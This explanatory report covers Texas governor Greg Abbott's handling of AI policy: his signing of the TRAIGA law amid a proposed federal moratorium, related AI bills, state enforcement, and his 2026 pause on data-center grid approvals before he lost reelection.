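In a five-sentence message filed with the act, Abbott wrote that lawmakers had spent a lot of time on AI bills that session. He added that Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, and that states that ignored it could lose substantial federal funds. "Because it is unclear what federal law may ultimately say ...", he wrote. He instructed executive agencies to do whatever was necessary to protect federal funding if Congress did bar enforcement.

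Abbott probably signed the bill because a signature was easier to undo than a veto, though he did not say so explicitly. If Congress overrode TRAIGA, Texas could stop enforcing it. If he vetoed the bill and Congress did nothing, Texas would have had no such law until at least 2027, unless he called a special session on it. Without this difference, uncertainty about Congress would have been as good a reason to veto the bill as to sign it.

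Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had rewritten the moratorium so that states regulating AI would lose money from a federal broadband program, which had allocated Texas $3.3 billion, according to GovTech's *Texas Gov. Signs Multiple AI Bills Despite Federal Moratorium*.

Abbott addressed his instruction to executive agencies, and he could expect the Department of Information Resources to suspend the sandbox if he asked. But he had no obvious way to make Paxton, a separately elected official, drop a case.

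Some coverage of the signing suggests that Abbott supported the law much more warmly. The National Law Review's *Texas AI Governance Law Signed by Governor* (2025) attributes to "Abbott's office" a statement that he was showing "Texas-style leadership in governing artificial intelligence" and that his support highlighted the value of states as "bipartisan national laboratories" for AI policy.

TCAI's *Historic moment* (2025) had printed the same words three days earlier, in quotation marks but without naming a speaker. The Transparency Coalition had campaigned for the bill, and the passage reads like praise from a supporter. It is also hard to reconcile with Abbott's own message, in which he was willing to defer to Congress. The coalition probably wrote the passage, so it is poor evidence of what Abbott thought.

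### What became of the moratorium

The U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill on July 1, 2025, nine days after Abbott signed TRAIGA. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Texas Adds New Type of State AI Law to U.S. Regulatory Mix* notes that the moratorium's supporters had by then shortened it to five years. Because the moratorium was removed, Abbott's instruction to agencies never took effect, and TRAIGA came into force on schedule.

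President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, the order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of state laws that conflicted with federal policy, but the department had not done so by early April 2026. The order also allowed federal agencies to make some grants, including rural broadband money, conditional on a state not enforcing such laws. This was much the same threat that had worried Abbott in June, except that it now came from the president.

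TRAIGA looks fairly safe from the order. The task force's main targets are laws that require bias testing or make companies alter truthful outputs, and TRAIGA does neither, as Driscoll (2026) points out in *Texas AI Law at 6 Months*. House Bill 1709 would have been far more vulnerable to the order. In March 2026 the White House also published a policy framework that would let states keep enforcing general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety.

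### The other AI bills

GovTech reported that Abbott signed four other AI bills on Sunday, June 22, but Chambers gives Friday, June 20, as the signing date for the two Senate bills.

- House Bill 2818 created an AI division in the Department of Information Resources to help state agencies use generative AI.
- House Bill 3512 requires government employees and officials to take annual training in AI and cybersecurity.
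- Senate Bill 441 made it a crime to produce or distribute sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, or to threaten to make them.
- Senate Bill 1964 requires an inventory of the AI systems that state agencies use, a code of ethics, and closer scrutiny of systems that influence important decisions on their own.

Several narrower bills from the same session also became law. House Bill 3133 gives social media platforms 48 hours to remove sexually explicit deepfakes after a complaint, and House Bill 581 requires age checks on websites whose tools can make sexual material. Senate Bill 815 bars insurers from using AI to decide against a patient when reviewing whether care is necessary. Senate Bill 1188 requires health care providers to review AI-generated medical records.

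### Enforcement since January 2026

TRAIGA had little visible effect in its first months. Driscoll found that by early June 2026 the state had sued nobody under the law and collected no penalties, the council had issued no guidance, and no sandbox participants had been announced.

Abbott appears not to have announced his three choices for the council. In November 2025 he appointed eight people to a different body with a similar name, the Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board. Most of them are senior officials at state agencies, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints Eight To Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board* (2025).

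Paxton kept using older laws. On October 23, 2026, he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Collin County, alleging that ChatGPT had helped mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). He asked the court to make OpenAI block minors from ChatGPT and get a court-appointed evaluator's approval for new models. Klibanoff also noted that Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, was funding Paxton's campaign for the U.S. Senate.

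These allegations come close to what TRAIGA prohibits, but *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* (Kite, 2026) describes the case as a consumer protection suit. Under TRAIGA, Paxton would have to give OpenAI 60 days to fix the problem before suing, then prove that it intentionally aimed to encourage suicide or violence. A claim that OpenAI misled customers about safety is much easier to prove. The suit supports the critics who thought existing law was enough, at least for the harms that have so far worried the attorney general most.

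Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, becomes attorney general on January 1, 2027, which gives him the sole power to sue under TRAIGA. He was a state senator in 2025, when every senator voted for the bill.

### Abbott on the harms of AI

Abbott has said little publicly about the dangers of AI itself. His TRAIGA message didn't mention loss of control over AI systems or catastrophic risk, and coverage of the law includes no statement from him on either. He banned DeepSeek from government devices because he was concerned about Chinese access to data. The main evidence of his position on deepfakes is his choice of Senate Bill 441 over House Bill 449 in 2025.

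Abbott has said more about children and technology. At a campaign stop in Corpus Christi on August 13, 2026, he proposed limiting laptops and tablets in public school classrooms in favor of books, handwriting and direct teaching. "Screens should support learning, not hinder it," he said (Guo, 2026, *Gov. Abbott proposes further screen limits in K-12 classrooms*). Lawmakers had banned cellphones in schools the year before, and some Texas districts had begun to restrict AI use by elementary school students. Abbott's proposal covered electronic devices in general, and he did not explain what the limits would be or how they would differ by grade. The proposal needed a vote of the Legislature in 2027, but he lost the election before lawmakers could take it up.

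## Why did Abbott go from courting data centers to pausing them?

Until the middle of 2026, Abbott promoted Texas as the place to build data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. That summer, while campaigning for reelection, he tried to restrict them, and on August 3 he ordered a halt to approvals for connecting new ones to the state's main power grid. His reason was most likely political, since opposition was growing in both parties and his opponent had already called for a moratorium. The strain on the grid was also a serious worry, but it had already been one in June, and the grid operator already had a plan for dealing with it.

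### The sales pitch

On November 14, 2025, Abbott joined Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in Midlothian, south of Dallas. Google announced it would spend $40 billion in Texas through 2027, partly on three new data centers in the Panhandle and West Texas. Abbott called the state "the epicenter of AI development" and said companies could combine innovation there with a growing energy supply.

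Texas also offered tax breaks. Since 2013 it has exempted qualifying data centers from the state's 6.25% sales tax on their equipment. In 2015, Abbott's first year as governor, lawmakers added a twenty-year exemption for projects that invest at least $500 million and create 40 jobs.

By August 2026, Texas had 335 operating data centers, second only to Virginia, and at least 248 more on the way, according to *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026).

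Abbott had already accepted some regulation. In June 2025, the month he signed TRAIGA, he signed Senate Bill 6, which covers "large loads", or customers that want at least 75 megawatts. That is roughly the peak demand of 15,000 to 20,000 Texas homes. These customers have to disclose information about their projects and cut their power use when the grid is short of power, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) explains.

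### The turn in summer 2026

In a letter on June 10, 2026, Abbott told the PUC, the state's electricity regulator, to make data centers pay for all the electric infrastructure they need. He also told it to ensure that connecting them "will result in reduced residential electrical bills". This second requirement is demanding, because a data center could cover all its own costs without lowering anyone else's bill.

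In the same letter, Abbott promised to work with lawmakers in the 2027 legislative session to require water-efficient cooling, annual reports on electricity and water use, and measures such as setbacks and noise reduction to protect neighbors. Data centers would also have to add to the state's generating capacity. He promised to repeal their sales tax exemptions, though the Office of the Texas Governor's press release, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026), used the milder phrase "phase out outdated tax incentives". Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas governor changes stance on data centers, calling for more regulations* (2026) described the letter as a retreat from his earlier embrace of the industry.

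The PUC and ERCOT, which runs the grid, responded with plans for stricter connection standards and a requirement that new data centers cut their power quickly when instructed. They also asked for new laws, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers*. One would require data centers to register with the state, and another would extend a law on foreign threats to infrastructure to cover large data centers.

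On June 30 Abbott went further and called for a ban on data centers in rural neighborhoods. Texas counties, unlike cities, generally have no zoning power, so rural residents have few ways to stop a project locally. A statewide ban would have needed a vote of the Legislature, which was not due to meet until January.

Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic state representative running against Abbott, wanted faster action. In July she called for a stop to all new approvals until lawmakers had passed protections. Bickerton (2026) reported in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* that she accused Abbott of creating a "Wild West of data centers". Abbott ordered a halt within about a month.

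### What the order required

In his letter of August 3, Abbott told the PUC and ERCOT to conduct "a comprehensive verification and audit" of every data center seeking a grid connection before they approved any more. They had to deny a connection to any project that failed to comply. His two main reasons were the volume of connection requests and some data centers' failure to comply with a PUC survey of their water and power use. ERCOT was considering requests for about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the grid had ever met, and about 90% of the new requests came from data centers.

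He then listed what each project had to disclose:

- tax breaks and other public money it had received or expected
- how much electricity it would use, and whether it was building or buying its own generation
- how much water it would use, where the water would come from and how it would cool its computers
- what it would do about noise, light, traffic and other effects on neighbors
- who owned and controlled it

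The same afternoon, ERCOT's notice to the market, *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026), announced that it would miss its August 7 deadline for sorting large projects in its queue because of Abbott's letter. Earlier in the summer, ERCOT had adopted a new process for studying these projects together instead of separately, starting with a group it called "Batch Zero". It first had to sort the applicants into those it had already studied enough, those that needed more study and those that would have to wait for a later round.

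Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* that ERCOT had already planned to audit several proposals, and that Abbott's order changed the timing and added requirements. The order nominally covered a queue of more than 1,800 projects, but ERCOT applied the strictest part only to the roughly 300 large projects that might qualify for Batch Zero.

ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) divides the work into two reviews:

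| | Eligibility verification | Community impact review |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Large loads of any kind provisionally in Batch Zero and not yet running | Data centers and cryptocurrency facilities of 25 megawatts or more, not yet running |
| What they must show | Depending on the project, control of the site, financial security, equipment orders, and contracts with builders and customers | The information on Abbott's list |
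| If they don't respond | ERCOT disqualifies them from Batch Zero | ERCOT identifies them in a confidential report |

Developers with inconsistent paperwork would get a chance to explain, and ERCOT planned to inspect some of the sites where developers wanted power soonest.

Abbott's harshest language therefore applied mainly to the first review. ERCOT's plan set no limit on water use, noise or tax breaks, so a company could truthfully report that it would use an enormous amount of water and still pass. Critics rightly complained that the audit lacked specifics, since Abbott had asked for information about harm to communities without telling regulators how much harm was acceptable.

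### Who the pause stopped

ERCOT also stopped giving large data centers and cryptocurrency facilities the final approval they need to switch on. Seventeen of them had finished every other step and expected to start by the end of 2026. Together they could eventually draw 6,608 megawatts, which is less than 2% of the queue Abbott was worried about but about 7% of the grid's record peak demand.

ERCOT let projects below 75 megawatts continue. It decided that the pause didn't apply to them because Batch Zero didn't cover them. In April it had counted 157 data center and cryptocurrency projects between 25 and 75 megawatts, with a combined demand of about 8,766 megawatts, more than that of the seventeen projects paused at the last step. The exemption is hard to reconcile with Abbott's letter, which referred to "all data centers".

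Companies could also keep building while they waited. The law firm Gibson Dunn concluded in *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) that the order was "not a moratorium on data center development", though newspapers widely called it one. The firm added that Abbott had set no deadline for the audit.

### Why no new law was needed

A large data center cannot draw power from the Texas grid until ERCOT approves it, so ERCOT could create a pause by withholding approval. It is less clear whether Abbott could compel ERCOT to do so. In his letter, he cited no statute that gave him that power.

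His influence came mostly from his power to appoint the PUC's five commissioners and choose their chair. But he can't fire them on his own, since removing one of his own appointees takes the agreement of two thirds of the senators present. The governor doesn't run ERCOT, which is a nonprofit corporation, but state law puts it under the PUC's authority. The governor, the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House also appoint the committee that selects most of ERCOT's board.

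Abbott's order was therefore closer to a firm request to people who had good reason to grant it. It couldn't suspend ERCOT's rules by itself, so ERCOT had to ask the PUC to excuse it from the August 7 deadline. The PUC agreed on August 20, according to Walton (2026), *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*.

The commissioners also softened the pause by letting ERCOT keep working on applications during the audit, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. ERCOT had asked to include six projects in its August stability study and as many as seventeen in November's, even though it had not finished classifying them. A project must go through one of these studies before it can switch on. Without the exception, the audit would have delayed projects due to start in the first half of 2027. ERCOT also kept its target of April 9, 2027, for the Batch Zero results.

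### The arguments over the pause

Opponents of data centers included Democrats and Republicans. They feared that the projects would destabilize the grid, use scarce water during droughts and bring pollution from new gas-fired generators, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Rural residents also complained that nobody had consulted them about the projects.

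The danger to the grid was probably smaller than Abbott's figure of 474 gigawatts suggested. Developers often ask for connections in several places and build in one, so ERCOT makes applicants disclose similar requests elsewhere. Many of the requests were also far from ready. ERCOT had reviewed 290 of the computer models that developers submit to show how their equipment will behave on the grid, and found only about 18% acceptable the first time.

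This is a decent argument for an audit, since Texas can't plan its grid without knowing which projects are real, but a weaker one for stopping the seventeen projects that had already completed every other step. The audit also delayed some of the planning it was supposed to help, because ERCOT postponed its long-term demand forecast until it had classified the Batch Zero projects.

The industry objected mainly to the delay. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated that the audit could hold up 49.8 gigawatts of data center demand and cost developers as much as $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

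But few companies wanted a public fight with Abbott. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Amazon made pledges in response to his demands. A week after the order, Patel (2026) reported in *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* that the Dallas developer Skybox and the bitcoin miner Mara were among a growing group to sign up. Warner and Thornton (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, also noted a series of industry statements expressing willingness to comply. The pledges were probably cheap for the largest companies, which can afford their own power plants and efficient cooling more easily than a small developer can. They also left open what would happen to a company that broke its pledge, since the rules Abbott wanted were not yet law.

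President Trump, the most prominent critic, called the policy a mistake. He had spent much of the previous year trying to stop states from obstructing AI, and now one of the largest Republican states was delaying data centers. Abbott defended the policy by arguing that Texas didn't have to choose; he had written in the August letter that affordable power, a reliable grid and enough water "can, and must, be achieved" alongside new jobs and investment.

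### Why August?

The size of the queue was probably not Abbott's main concern, since he could have acted on it earlier. When ERCOT adopted the Batch Zero process in June, it was already tracking more than 438 gigawatts of requests, about 89% of them from data centers. By August the total had risen by about 8%. ERCOT had also designed Batch Zero to deal with the large queue, after more than 200 hours of public discussion.

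The politics had changed much more. *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold* (Webb, 2026) called the order a "striking reversal" and noted that Abbott was up for reelection in November. Hinojosa's call for a moratorium had left him defending an industry that many of his own voters disliked. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reported that the pause also guaranteed that ERCOT would approve no large data center before the election.

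Abbott's order fits an electoral explanation better than a technical one, because the same engineering facts had led only to a letter and some promises in June. This doesn't prove that his stated reasons were insincere, and he could have been responding to voters and still have been right about the problem. Some companies had ignored a survey that regulators needed, and legislative hearings over the summer had raised new questions about the effects on local communities.

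### Environmental permits, and the state of the audit

On September 21 Abbott extended the pause to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), telling it to stop approving permits for data centers until ERCOT "completes its review". The agency, whose three commissioners the governor also appoints, issues permits for air pollution and for stormwater runoff from construction sites.

Some permitting continued after Abbott's order. Two advocacy groups, FracTracker Alliance and Public Citizen, found 35 permitting actions in the weeks that followed, according to *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026). The permitting agency had an automated system that cleared some construction permits. After the groups complained, the agency suspended the permits, shut down the whole electronic system and made companies apply on paper.

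The environmental pause ended on or soon after November 13, ten days after Abbott lost the election. His office told the agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information about community impacts, and the agency resumed its normal reviews. But ERCOT had not yet published any findings. Kathryn Guerra of Public Citizen objected that the agency was issuing permits without sharing the results or explaining how it would use them. Sam Law of FracTracker called the episode "political theatre" and asked for a true moratorium.

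The grid pause appears to still be in force in early December 2026. ERCOT tied it to the eligibility verification and plans to report the results on December 10. The PUC is due to discuss them on December 17. The public therefore doesn't yet know which projects pass. The only audit result so far is that 93% of 465 projects had answered ERCOT's questions about community impacts, which ERCOT reported to the PUC on November 5. That should be enough to describe the industry fairly well, though the 7% that didn't answer may include some of the worst projects.

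The findings on tax breaks may matter most to lawmakers in 2027. According to a November headline in The Gilmer Mirror, Texas cities and counties give up $1 billion in local taxes for data centers, with few jobs guaranteed in return.

### The election and what Hinojosa can do

Hinojosa defeated Abbott on November 3, 2026, and Abbott conceded that night, according to KXXV's *Rep. Hinojosa projected to beat incumbent Abbott in Texas governor race* (2026). She will be the first Democratic governor of Texas since Ann Richards, who left office in January 1995.

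Explanations for Abbott's defeat have included education and the cost of living. Hinojosa also campaigned heavily on data centers, but there is little reason to think the issue decided the race. By the fall both candidates supported some kind of pause, so the difference between them on this issue was less clear.

Abbott's pause was to last until the audit was complete, while Hinojosa promised an "immediate moratorium" until the Legislature passes what she calls real protections. She wants to require data center companies to hire skilled union labor and to ban the nondisclosure agreements that keep their plans secret. Many of the other protections could resemble Abbott's June list. Troutman Pepper Locke expects the PUC to ask lawmakers for more power over the industry.

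Approvals for large data centers could resume before she would take office. The Legislature convenes on January 12, 2027, and Texas swears in a new governor on the Tuesday after lawmakers organize, which should be January 19. The PUC will discuss the audit a month before that, while Abbott is still governor.

If they do, she may find it harder to stop them than he did. She will inherit a PUC full of Abbott's appointees. She can name a new chair from among them, but the constitution lets only the governor who appointed an official seek their removal with the Senate's consent. The commissioners cooperated when Abbott wrote to them in August, but they may not do the same for her.
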